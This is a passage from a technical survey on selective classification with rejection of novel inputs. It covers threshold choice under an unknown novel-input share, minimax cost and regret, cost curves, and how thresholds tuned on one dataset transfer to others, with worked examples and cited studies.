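Franc and colleagues recommend a minimum precision when the share of novel inputs, π, is known. When it is not, they suggest that the designer choose a minimum acceptance rate for known inputs, φ_min, and a maximum acceptance rate for novel inputs, ρ_max, and minimise the selective risk within those limits. None of these quantities depends on π. The best rule is again a threshold on r(x) + μg(x), but μ has no simple formula, so the designer has to search for it. The designer also no longer has to compare years of error with minutes of work, since only the classifier's errors need a loss.

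The two limits may be impossible to meet together. Franc and colleagues advise plotting the achievable pairs of φ and ρ before choosing, and their tests on real images show how much these pairs vary. They required a classifier of handwritten digits to accept 80% of known inputs, and set ρ_max to the worst rate among the methods they compared. The worst rate was 8% when the novel inputs came from notMNIST, a set of printed letters, and 29% when they were CIFAR-10 photographs. Every method would have met a limit of 10% in the first case, but at least one would have missed it in the second. They used measures that do not depend on π because more than half of the benchmark's inputs were novel, which they considered unrealistic.

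Narasimhan and colleagues describe a related goal from Katz-Samuels and colleagues: minimise ρ while limiting both the fraction of known inputs rejected and the fraction accepted but misclassified. The fraction of all inputs accepted is (1 − π)φ + πρ, so if φ stays fixed, the rule that accepts the fewest inputs overall also accepts the fewest novel ones. A designer can therefore minimise ρ on an unlabelled deployment sample without knowing ρ or π. This does not work with a rejection budget, because φ can then change.

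### A weighted goal with a simple threshold

In 2024, Franc and colleagues replaced the cap on ρ with a weight α between 0 and 1. Their goal is to minimise

(1 − α) · selective risk + α · ρ, subject to φ ≥ φ_min.

They constrain φ instead of the fraction of all inputs accepted because the share of novel inputs is unknown and often changes. They call this goal a slight generalisation of the one by Xia and Bouganis, but Xia and Bouganis's goal depends on the share.

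The best score for this goal can be derived in three steps. First, the designer need only consider rules that accept exactly a fraction φ_min of known inputs. Suppose a rule accepts a times as many, with a greater than 1. If the system keeps each accepted input with probability 1/a and rejects the rest, φ falls to φ_min. The selective risk does not change, because errors and correct answers fall by the same factor. ρ also falls, so the new rule is at least as good as the old one.

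Second, with φ fixed at φ_min, the selective risk is ∫ p_I(x) r(x) c(x) dx / φ_min. Accepting x then adds

(1 − α)/φ_min · p_I(x) r(x) + α · p_O(x)

to the quantity being minimised, and adds p_I(x) to the known acceptance rate. Third, the cheapest way to reach φ_min is to accept the inputs with the lowest ratio of the first amount to the second. Dividing by p_I(x) and multiplying by φ_min/(1 − α), which does not change the order, gives the score

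s(x) = r(x) + [α · φ_min / (1 − α)] · g(x).

The designer chooses both numbers in the bracket. The threshold is the score below which a fraction φ_min of known inputs falls, so the designer can set it using only known inputs, without their labels. With φ_min = 95% and a calibration set of 1,000 known inputs, the designer computes their scores, sorts them and sets the threshold at the 950th lowest.

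The system will then accept about 95% of new known inputs even if the estimate of g(x) is poor. A poor estimate raises the novel acceptance rate or the selective risk, neither of which affects the threshold calculation. A good estimate still requires information about the novel inputs, which the POSCOD algorithm takes from an unlabelled deployment sample.

In the same paper, Franc and colleagues compare their goal with a version that sets a minimum fraction of all inputs to accept, which amounts to a rejection budget. They note that this version has no explicit formula for the weight on g(x), and say that it needs a sample of purely novel inputs. The claim about the sample seems too strong, since Narasimhan and colleagues' procedure can work from an unlabelled mixture. Franc and colleagues also accept that the choice depends on whether the application requires the system to answer a certain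 fraction of known inputs or of all inputs.

The new score has the same form as the cost-based one, so any choice of α corresponds to a share. The two weights on g(x) are equal when

α · φ_min / (1 − α) = (ε2 − ε3) · π / (1 − π).

Franc and colleagues use this correspondence in one of their proofs. They set α to 0.5 in their main tests. With φ_min = 95% and ε2 − ε3 = 1, this value gives the same ranking of inputs as the cost-based rule would if 49% of them were novel. To match a novel share of 10%, α would have to be about 0.105.

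The difference matters for the two inputs x1 (r = 0.15, g = 0.05) and x2 (r = 0.02, g = 0.4). With α = 0.5, their scores are 0.20 and 0.40, so the system rejects x2 first. With α = 0.105, the scores are 0.156 and 0.065, so it rejects x1 first. The goal is independent of π in that nothing has to change when the share does, but a designer who cares about total losses still needs some idea of the share to choose α sensibly.

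### What happens under a fixed rule

A rule with fixed rates can have very different effects at different shares. The fraction of all inputs that it rejects is (1 − π)(1 − φ) + π(1 − ρ). The people who use its answers may care more about the fraction of accepted inputs that are faults, either because the classifier got them wrong or because they are novel. If R is the selective risk with 0/1 loss, this fraction is

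F = [(1 − π)φR + πρ] / [(1 − π)φ + πρ].

The table shows both fractions for rules A and B. Their values of φ, ρ and R are the same in every row.

| Share of novel inputs π | A: inputs rejected | A: faults among accepted | B: inputs rejected | B: faults among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 33.0% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 7.3% | 36.0% | 2.5% |
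| 20% | 18.0% | 11.0% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 48.0% | 6.7% |

Under rule A, when the share of novel inputs rises from 1% to 30%, the number of inputs sent to reviewers rises from 57 to 245 in every 1,000. The type of work also changes. At a share of 1%, seven in eight of the rejected inputs are known, and a reviewer can give most of them one of the classifier's labels. At 30%, six in seven are novel and fit none of those labels.

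As the share of novel inputs rises, faults also make up a larger proportion of accepted inputs, even though the classifier's error rate on accepted known inputs stays at 4%. About 93% of the faults are ordinary misclassifications when the share is 1%, but about 77% are novel inputs when it is 30%. Rule A keeps faults to at most 10% of accepted inputs only up to a share of 17%.

Xia and Bouganis's original goal is closely related to this quantity. They give a misclassified known input a loss of β and an accepted novel input a loss of 1 − β, then average the loss over all accepted inputs. With β = 0.5, the result is half of F. Narasimhan and colleagues' test measure is similar, but gives accepted novel inputs three times as much weight as misclassified known ones. This weighting helps explain why the softmax score's loss on house numbers rose so steeply with the share of novel inputs.

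### When to fix rates and when to fix consequences

Fixed rates make sense when the designer must guarantee something about each input of a given kind. An employer might promise that a face-recognition door will admit staff on at least 95% of their attempts, however many strangers try it. A safety rule might require that each dangerous object have at most a 1% chance of passing a scanner. Rates are also useful to a manufacturer that sells the same classifier to many hospitals. It can check φ before delivery, and φ will be the same wherever the known inputs are the same, even if the hospitals have different shares of novel inputs. For ρ to stay the same too, the novel inputs must be of a similar kind.

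However, if almost no novel inputs arrive, fixing a rate with a strict cap on ρ may lead the system to reject many known inputs for little benefit, as rule B does.

It is better to fix consequences when a resource is limited or when someone relies on the accepted answers as a group. A hospital with two reviewers cannot process 245 scans in the time it has for 57. A researcher who uses a classifier to count species needs to know what fraction of the labels are wrong, and gains little from separate rates for known and novel pictures. If all the losses are in money, average loss is probably the most natural goal, because it also accounts for how often each outcome occurs.

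The choice of goal affects who bears the burden when the share of novel inputs rises. In the example with plain, ambiguous and odd inputs, the best rule for a 20% budget at a share of 10% leaves faults in 6.9% of accepted inputs. If the share rises to 30%, the designer can keep the rule or change it to stay within the budget.

| Policy at a share of 30% | Inputs rejected | Faults among accepted |
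|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 34.5% | 11.6% |
| Keep the budget | 20.0% | 22.5% |

If the rule stays fixed, the reviewers have about 70% more work and the answers get somewhat worse. If the budget stays fixed, the reviewers' workload does not increase, but the fraction of faults more than triples. A steady rejection rate under a fixed budget therefore does not show that the system is still working well.

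If T is the fraction of all inputs accepted, which the system's log shows, the formula for F becomes

F = 1 − (1 − π) · φ · (1 − R) / T.

The novel acceptance rate no longer appears, and φ and R come from the calibration set, so the only unknown is π. In the earlier case where rule A accepts 88.5% of all inputs, F is 7.3% if π is 10%, but 16% if π is 19%.

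## Choosing a rule for a range of possible shares

A designer who doesn't know the share of novel inputs, π, can often still set limits on it. A hospital might know from experience that at most 15% of its scans show the wrong organ. Such limits may be enough to choose a rule, because the average loss per input depends on π in a simple way.

### Costs as straight lines

If a fixed rule costs k per known input and n per novel input, its overall cost is

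(1 − π) · k + π · n = k + (n − k) · π.

This is a straight line in π, which starts at k when every input is known and ends at n when every input is novel. The lines for the three rules in the running example are:

- Rule A (lenient): 0.048 + 0.252π
- Rule B (strict): 0.067 + 0.033π
- Rule C (rejects everything): 0.200 − 0.200π

| Share of novel inputs π | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Cheapest |
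|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.200 | A |
| 5% | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.190 | A |
| 15% | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.170 | B |
| 57% | 0.192 | 0.086 | 0.086 | B and C |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | C |

The lowest available cost follows A's line up to a share of 8.7%, then B's line up to 57%, then C's. This path, called the lower envelope of the three lines, is concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. Because the lines are straight, each rule's cost at a share halfway between two others is the average of its costs at those two shares, and neither of those costs can be below the envelope. The lowest cost at the middle share is therefore at least the average of the lowest costs at the outer two. The same argument works for any number of rules and for any share between the outer two.

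If the designer can adjust the weight on g(x) freely, nearly every share may have its own best rule, and the envelope becomes a curve. The line for each best rule touches the curve at the share it was built for and lies on or above it everywhere else. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, draw the same picture for a two-class classifier when the proportions of the classes may change. (They call the curve convex, but in the usual terminology it is concave.)

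A wrong guess about the share adds a loss equal to the gap between the chosen rule's line and the envelope at the true share. If the designer guesses 5% and chooses A, but the share is really 25%, the average loss per input is 0.111 instead of the 0.075 that B would have given, an increase of 0.036. Guessing 25% when the share is 5% adds only 0.008. Where the envelope is a smooth curve, the gap grows roughly with the square of the error in the guess, so small errors add very little loss.

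### Worst-case cost and worst-case regret

One way to use an interval is to choose the rule whose highest loss within it is lowest. This is the minimax criterion, which comes from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. Wald proposed the theory in 1939 to replace the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis tests, which limits one kind of error and minimises the other (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*).

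A straight line is highest at one end, so the designer only has to check the two ends of the interval. Over all shares from 0 to 100%, the worst-case loss is 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C, so the criterion selects B.

Choosing between rules at random can lower the worst-case cost further. Suppose the system uses B on each input with probability 86% and otherwise rejects the input. The cost is then about 0.086 for both known and novel inputs, so it doesn't depend on the share of novel inputs. No mixture of the three rules has a lower worst-case cost, because each of the three rules has a cost of at least 0.086 when 57% of inputs are novel.

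The lowest worst-case cost thus equals the highest point of the envelope, an instance of the minimax theorem. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, use the theorem to build classifiers for uncertain class proportions. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the best classifier for the current proportions, then shifts the proportions towards the classes with higher error costs, until it reaches the least favourable proportions, where the envelope is highest. With only known and novel inputs to balance, searching over the single number π is enough.

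The other classical criterion is minimax regret. A rule's regret at a given share is the difference between its cost and the lowest available cost at that share, and the designer chooses the rule whose largest regret is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) attributes the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Dominitz and Manski favour the criterion because a rule with a small maximum regret is close to the best under all the conditions considered. If a rule's largest regret is 0.02, for example, its cost is within 0.02 of the lowest available cost at every possible share.

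Regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it also peaks at an end of the interval. For shares from 0 to 15%, the two criteria disagree:

| Rule | Cost at 0% | Cost at 15% | Worst-case cost | Regret at 0% | Regret at 15% | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.067 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.019 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.200 | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.152 |

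B has the lower worst-case cost, but A has the lower worst-case regret. Both rules cost most when 15% of inputs are novel, so comparing worst-case costs ignores how much B costs when few inputs are novel. Regret takes both ends of the interval into account. With only two rules, as here, the minimax-regret choice is the one with the lower cost at the middle of the interval, because each rule's cost is a straight line and the gap between the lines grows at the same rate on either side of their crossing. The middle is 7.5%, just below the crossing at 8.7%, so the choice is A. It would be B if the upper limit were above 17.4%. Using A for 58% of inputs and B for the rest reduces the worst-case regret to 0.008.

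Regret is probably the better criterion for most designers, since part of the loss at a high share of novel inputs is unavoidable whichever rule they choose. Worst-case loss makes more sense if losses above some level would be ruinous.

When rules are compared by worst-case regret, adding a rule can change which one is selected, even if the added rule is not selected itself. Suppose the designer also considers a very strict rule D, with a loss of 0.072 per known input and 0.03 per novel one. When 15% of inputs are novel, D's average loss is 0.066, which is less than B's, so A's worst-case regret rises to 0.020. B's is still 0.019 and D's is 0.024. The selection therefore changes from A to B, although the losses of A and B have not changed.

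Checking the ends of the range also works for the fraction of faults among accepted inputs. This fraction always rises with the share of novel inputs, though along a curve, so the worst case is at the upper limit. At a 15% share, the fraction is 9.1% for A and 3.4% for B.

### The convex hull and cost curves

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, study a similar choice between two-class classifiers when the class proportions and error costs are uncertain. They start from an ROC graph, which plots the fraction of positive cases a classifier catches against the fraction of negative cases it wrongly flags. Each classifier with a fixed threshold is one point. They draw the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Only classifiers on its upper-left edge can have the lowest expected cost for any combination of proportions and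 error costs, so the designer can discard the others.

For a combined rejector, a plot of cost per known input against cost per novel input includes the classifier's errors on accepted known inputs, which a graph of φ against ρ leaves out. The useful rules are on the lower-left edge of the convex hull of the plotted points. A, B and C are all on this edge. A rule with a cost of 0.060 per known input and 0.25 per novel input would not be, because at every share of novel inputs either A or B has a lower overall cost. This is true even though the rule has a lower cost than B on known inputs and a lower cost than A on novel ones.

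A range of possible conditions corresponds to a segment of the hull. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, negative cases are five times as common as positive ones, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a missed positive costs $200 to $250. The same classifier is best throughout that range, so the uncertainty hardly matters. Over a wider range, each of three classifiers is best under some conditions. Provost and Fawcett also compared several learning methods on ten public data sets and found that a single method was best under all conditions for only one data set.

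Their solution is to keep every classifier on the hull and choose between them during use, adjusting the choice if, say, there are too many false alarms. A designer could keep A, B and C in the same way. But feedback about a rejector is one-sided, because reviewers see the inputs that the system rejects, while perhaps nobody notices the novel inputs that it accepts.

Drummond and Holte, in *Explicitly Representing Expected Cost*, turn each point on the ROC graph into a line showing cost under different conditions, a method they develop further in *Cost Curves* (2006). With equal error costs, the horizontal axis is the share of positive cases and the vertical axis is the error rate. The lower envelope of the lines contains the same information as the convex hull, but shows more clearly where one classifier overtakes another and by how much. On a set of Japanese credit applications, for example,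 a one-question decision rule had a lower error rate than a full decision tree when more than 44.5% of cases were positive.

Drummond and Holte stress that what matters is the share in deployment, which test data may not reflect. In one widely used set of DNA sequences, the ratio of positive to negative examples is 1 to 1, but in real DNA it is closer to 1 to 20. Their graphs also show when a classifier does worse than giving every input the same label. When they approximately repeated an earlier experiment on sonar data, this was true of the trained classifiers at two of the four cost settings. In the running example, B is worse than rejecting everything when the share of novel inputs is above 57%.

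### Are worst cases too cautious?

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues object that minimax cost can be far too pessimistic. They give the example of a company planning a direct-mail campaign without knowing what fraction of people might buy. Minimising the worst possible loss can amount to assuming that nobody will buy, in which case the company would send nothing.

The mixture of B and C has the same problem. It is designed for a novel share of 57%, which few systems are likely to encounter. At a share of 5%, its loss is 0.086 per input, about 40% more than A's, and it rejects 40% of known inputs.

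Gilet and colleagues respond to this objection by narrowing the range. Experts set a lower and an upper limit for each class's share, such as the highest plausible frequency of a disease, and the algorithm finds the worst case only among proportions within those limits. Statisticians call this Γ-minimax, where Γ is the set of proportions considered possible. The next table shows which of A, B and C each criterion selects for several intervals when mixing is not allowed.

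| Interval for π | Lowest worst-case cost | Lowest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | B, 0.100 | B, 0.100 |
| 0–15% | B, 0.072 | A, 0.014 |
| 0–5% | A, 0.061 | A, 0 |
| 10–20% | B, 0.074 | B, 0 |

Knowing that the share is at most 15% removes most of the possible regret. In the last two rows, the whole interval lies on one side of the 8.7% crossing, so learning the exact share would not change the choice.

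Gilet and colleagues tested wider limits using the records of 3,658 patients, 15% of whom developed heart disease within ten years. As they widened the limits around 15%, the classifier's error rates for the two groups became more equal, and it recognised more of the patients who would fall ill. But the overall error rate it had to allow for also rose. Choosing the limits is therefore partly a judgement about which errors matter.

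Dominitz and Manski found a similar benefit from ruling out implausible cases. They studied choosing between two treatments based on whether the predicted probability of an illness exceeds a threshold. Some of their prediction models could not represent the true probabilities. When any pattern of probabilities was possible, using such a model or a poor threshold led to much higher maximum regret than using the correct model with the right threshold. When they assumed that the probability never falls as a measured risk factor rises, the maximum regret of the inaccurate models was often close to zero if the thresholds were well chosen. The best threshold for an inaccurate model could differ from the theoretically correct one. Similarly, ε1 may not be the best threshold for a rejector that uses rough estimates of r(x) and g(x).

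A narrow interval helps only if it contains the true share. If a designer trusts a limit of 5% and chooses A, but the share reaches 40%, the loss will be 0.149 per input, compared with 0.080 for B. An unlabelled sample from deployment can help justify a narrower interval.

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to average over the possible shares. Drummond and Holte describe a proposal by Adams and Hand that experts give a rough probability distribution for the operating conditions. If each rule's cost is linear in π, only the mean of the distribution matters, because a rule's average cost equals its cost at the mean share. If the designer thinks that the share is 2% with probability 0.9 and 40% with probability 0.1, the mean is 5.8% and A has the lowest expected cost. The designer must then accept a 10% chance that A's cost will be high.

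### When the kind of novelty changes too

The lines stay fixed only if the kind of novel input stays the same, because a different kind moves their right-hand ends. In the earlier case of nearer novelty, where A accepts 80% of novel inputs and B accepts 70%, B's worst-case cost over the same interval for π, 0 to 15%, more than doubles from 0.072 to 0.162. B then loses its advantage, since A's worst-case cost is 0.161. Changed conditions, such as a dirty lens, can also move the left-hand ends.

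If nothing is known about the kind of novelty, the rule accepts every novel input in the worst case. Each novel input then adds a loss of 1 under both A and B, so B's strictness doesn't help. For shares of novel inputs from 0 to 15%, the worst-case losses are 0.191 for A, 0.207 for B and 0.200 for C. If the upper limit is above about 16%, rejecting everything has the lowest worst-case loss.

*Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran, 2025) analyses a problem of this type. A detector receives a batch of observations from one of two known distributions and must decide which, but an adversary may have replaced some of the observations with values of its choice. The detector may abstain, which counts as an error only if there was no adversary. The paper's detector picks a distribution if the observed frequencies are close enough to it, and otherwise abstains.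 When the adversary can replace only randomly selected observations, the detector's thresholds do not depend on the fraction replaced, although the error guarantee does. The result does not carry over directly to a rejector that handles each input separately, because the detector relies on the frequencies in a whole batch.

Few papers seem to address how to choose a combined rejector for an interval of shares. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) says that few papers consider selective classification under any change in the data distribution. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses density ratios to decide when a classifier should pass an input to an expert, and mentions a connection with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst-case loss over a set of distributions. This optimisation could in principle cover uncertainty about both the share and the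 kind of novel inputs, but the designer would still have to specify which kinds are plausible.

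## What happens when a threshold tuned on one data set is used on another

In the comparisons so far, each rule's acceptance rates were given. In practice, a designer measures them on a tuning set, a collection of labelled inputs that may include novel ones, and picks the threshold that performs best there. The inputs in use can differ from the tuning set in several ways, and these differences harm the rule's performance in different ways.

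### Four causes of failure

Suppose that rules A and B use the same score and that B has the lower threshold.

The tuning set may contain a different share of failures (novel inputs and misclassified known inputs) than the data in use. If half of the tuning set is novel, A has an average loss of 0.174 per input and B has 0.084, so the designer chooses B. But if only 2% of inputs in use are novel, B's loss is 0.068, while A's would have been 0.053. B still accepts the same fractions of known and novel inputs as before. The best rule depends on the share of novel inputs, and the designer weighted those fractions by the share in the tuning set instead of the share in use.

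The novel inputs in the tuning set may also differ in kind from those that arrive in use. Suppose the designer will tolerate accepting at most 10% of novel inputs and chooses A, which accepts 5% of those in the tuning set. These are far from the known classes. The novel inputs that arrive in use are nearer to the known classes, and A accepts 30% of them. The known acceptance rate φ stays at 95%, so a check on known inputs would not reveal the problem.

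Third, the scores of known inputs may drift. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the mean accepts 95% of them. If a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold accepts 87%. If the camera lowers every score by that much, the threshold accepts 98%, and it probably accepts more misclassified and novel inputs too.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's mammography system, which did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When 12 sites ran it on 9,266 new cases, without letting it influence care, the researchers found that the data had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating. Face matching has a similar problem. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) calls a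 score threshold "simple but brittle" because the ideal value depends on the matching software, the operating conditions and the population, so each deployment needs its own threshold.

Finally, the mix of known classes may change. Suppose the threshold accepts 99% of lions and 91% of tigers. With equal numbers of each, φ is 95%. If 90% of the animals are tigers, φ falls to 91.8%, although lions and tigers look the same as before.

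The system's log may not show which of these has happened. In the last example, the system rejects 8.2% of inputs even though none are novel, while Rule A rejects 8.3% when 5% of inputs are novel and the class mix is unchanged. The designer needs some recent labeled inputs to tell the two apart.

### Tuning with and without the expected failures

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much it helps to know in advance which failures will occur. They used two trained networks for each of three data sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers). On every network they tested four scores: the largest softmax probability, the energy score, and two scores based on how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training examples. They call each combination of a score and a network a monitor, which gave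 them 24 monitors.

Each monitor was tested on nine threats: three sets of images from novel classes, three changes in conditions (altered brightness, pixelation and blur), and three adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the classifier fail. A monitor had to reject the classifier's wrong answers and accept its right ones, so it had to accept a blurred image that the classifier labelled correctly.

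For each threat, the researchers set the threshold on four different tuning sets:

- known inputs only
- known inputs and examples of the target threat
- known inputs and examples of the other eight threats
- known inputs and examples of all nine threats

They then tested the threshold on fresh known inputs mixed with fresh examples of the target threat. Combining 24 monitors, nine threats and four tuning sets gave 864 runs.

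They first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the fraction of failures that the monitor rejects. Precision here is the fraction of rejected inputs that are failures, not the precision κ of accepted inputs defined earlier. In 116 of the 864 runs (about 13%), the chosen threshold rejected every test input.

Dang and colleagues trace this to class imbalance. A classifier makes few mistakes on known inputs, so a tuning set of known inputs contains few failures, while one with eight or nine threats contains many. The formula for F1 shows why this matters. If q is the share of failures in the tuning set, a is the recall, and f is the fraction of correct answers rejected, then

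F1 = 2qa / (q + qa + (1 − q)f).

Rejecting everything makes a and f both 1, so F1 becomes 2q/(1 + q). If half of the tuning set consists of failures, this gives an F1 of 0.67, while a sensible threshold that rejects 80% of failures and only 5% of correct answers has an F1 of 0.86. If 90% of the set consists of failures, rejecting everything has the higher F1, at 0.95 against 0.89 for the sensible threshold.

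They tried two remedies. The first kept F1 but oversampled the rarer group, repeating its examples until there were between 0.4 and 0.6 failures for every correct answer. The second replaced F1 with the g-mean, √(a(1 − f)), which does not contain q and is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Oversampled F1 generally produced stricter thresholds that caught more failures, while the g-mean rejected fewer correct answers. Both did better on the balanced measures than the convention of accepting 95% of correct answers. But oversampling fixes the share of failures at about a third, which may be as far from the share in deployment as the original share was.

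The researchers found that a monitor does not do as well if the designer sets the threshold without knowing the threat. They ranked four tuning sets in 216 cases for each remedy, and the set that combined known inputs with the target threat ranked best. Including the target gave no advantage when the other eight threats were also in the tuning set. Tuning on all nine gave results statistically equivalent to tuning on the other eight, probably because the target's examples were too diluted to affect the threshold.

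The researchers also tested whether adding a pool of other threats to the known inputs helps. The pool improved results when the threshold was tuned with oversampled F1 but worsened them when it was tuned with the g-mean. The researchers then compared the better version of each approach, which was the g-mean for known inputs alone and oversampled F1 for known inputs plus the pool. Known inputs alone gave better g-means on the test data (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance), and F1 did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). They advise using known inputs alone and the g-mean if the threat is unknown, and adding only the specific threat if it is known.

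The thresholds differed widely in one of their cases, which used a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a score that measured how far an input's features were from those of each class, and an adversarial attack called FGSM.

| Tuning set | Measure used for tuning | Failures rejected | Correct answers accepted | G-mean on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known only | oversampled F1 | 97% | 55% | 0.730 |
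| Known and target | oversampled F1 | 91% | 68% | 0.787 |
| Known and others | oversampled F1 | 94% | 65% | 0.780 |
| Known only | g-mean | 91% | 68% | 0.787 |
| Known and target | g-mean | 88% | 71% | 0.791 |
| Known and others | g-mean | 61% | 84% | 0.719 |

The rows all use the same score and differ only in the threshold. The score ranks a random failure above a random correct answer 85% of the time. In the last row, the other threats included strange-looking images that the classifier still labelled correctly. These images had high scores, so a high threshold that accepted them gave a better g-mean. In the test, that threshold also accepted 39% of the failures.

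The researchers picked this case because its results varied most, so the differences are usually smaller. It is hard to say how much smaller, because their statistical tests compare ranks. Adding a threat to the tuning set changes both the share and the kind of failures, so the F1 results mix two of the four causes. The g-mean results are better evidence that the kind of failure matters on its own.

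### One threshold for several kinds of novelty

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, pointed out that benchmarks often allow a separate threshold for each set of novel images. A deployed system needs one threshold for all inputs, so they tested two detectors for a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single threshold. ODIN slightly alters the input, then computes an adjusted softmax score. SNGP changes the network so that its features better preserve the distances between inputs.

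One threshold was set to accept 95% of known inputs. Another was set using CIFAR-100 photographs as the novel inputs, so that the detector wrongly rejected the same fraction of known inputs as it wrongly accepted of novel ones. Both thresholds were then kept unchanged for three other sets of novel images.

| Detector and threshold | Known inputs rejected | Tiny ImageNet objects accepted | LSUN scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
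|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, 95% of known accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, 95% of known accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, tuned on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

A designer who tested ODIN only on Tiny ImageNet would expect a novel acceptance rate ρ of about 4%, but could get 51% with other novel inputs. Tuning on the "hardest" novel images is not a general solution, because which images are hardest depends on the detector. House numbers were the hardest of the three sets for ODIN and among the easiest for SNGP. Because CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, tuning on it gave strict thresholds. These caught most novel images in the other sets but also rejected three or four times as many known inputs.

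Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure meant to reward detectors whose performance is less sensitive to the exact threshold. It requires scores between 0 and 1. For each threshold t, let φ(t) and ρ(t) be the fractions of known and novel inputs accepted. The area under the threshold curve is

AUTC = ½ ∫₀¹ [1 − φ(t) + ρ(t)] dt,

and lower is better. In one of their invented examples, two detectors both separate known from novel inputs perfectly, so the usual ranking measure gives each of them 100%. One leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores and has an AUTC of 0.05. The other leaves a narrow gap, where a small mistake in the threshold would do much more harm, and has an AUTC of 0.43.

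The formula can be simplified. The area under 1 − φ(t) equals the mean score of known inputs, and the area under ρ(t) equals one minus the mean score of novel inputs. Therefore

AUTC = ½ (1 + mean known score − mean novel score).

AUTC depends only on two averages, whereas a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs depends on the highest 5% of their scores, so the two can rank methods differently. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), but at the 95% threshold it accepts more than three times as many novel images. Squaring every score and the threshold would also change the AUTC without changing any decision.

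Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations affect the measure, and that it weights both kinds of error equally. They recommend also reporting the error rates at one fixed threshold, chosen without using the novel images in the final test. These error rates are probably more useful to a designer than the measure itself.

### A separate threshold for each class

Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes the problem in the example with lions and tigers. The overall φ is an average of the classes' acceptance rates, weighted by how common each class is. If every class has an acceptance rate of 95%, φ is 95% for any mix of classes.

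Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tried this on seven trained classifiers. An input's true class is unknown when a system is in use, so the system applies the threshold for the predicted class. The table shows four of the classifiers, with a score based on the largest raw output. The ranges run from the class with the lowest acceptance rate to the class with the highest, and ρ is averaged over many sets of novel images.

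| Known inputs | Classes | Range of φ, one threshold | Range of φ, class thresholds | ρ, one threshold | ρ, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.2–97.5% | 94.9–95.0% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 75.9–100% | 93.3–95.0% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.8–100% | 93.9–95.0% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.9–100% | 90.0–94.9% | 57% | 65% |

With one threshold for all of ImageNet, the system would reject more than a quarter of the known inputs in the worst class. Another score, which draws a boundary around the known inputs, did much worse on one class of traffic sign, accepting only 0.8% of its inputs even though it accepted 95% overall.

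In a simulation with CIFAR-10, Guarrera and colleagues drew random mixes of classes for tuning the threshold and for using it. The more the two mixes differed, the further the rejection rate for known inputs could move from the intended 5%. They report a typical deviation of about one percentage point. An increase of that size means a fifth more wrongful rejections, which matters because known inputs usually make up most of what a system receives. An attacker could also cause many false alarms by sending many inputs from a class that the detector often rejects.

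The rates reported with class thresholds look better than a designer should expect. With 1,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10's test set, chance alone would make the classes' rates vary by about 0.7 percentage points on new images. The reported variation is 0.03 points, so the researchers probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds. The method also needs enough examples of every class, as they acknowledge. With 50 labelled images of a class, the two or three highest scores determine its 95% threshold.

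*Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection* (2024) also sets a separate threshold for each class, at the 99th percentile of its examples' distances from the class centre, and reports more accurate results than with a single threshold. Neither method keeps the error rate constant when the mix of classes changes. If the classifier misclassifies tigers more often than lions, a larger share of tigers will raise the selective risk, even if the system accepts 95% of each.

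### Tests that reset the threshold

Many published comparisons cannot show whether a threshold tuned on one data set works on another, because the researchers choose a new threshold for each test. For example, when Narasimhan and colleagues tested methods with 25% and 75% novel inputs, they reset each method's threshold or loss setting for every rejection rate.

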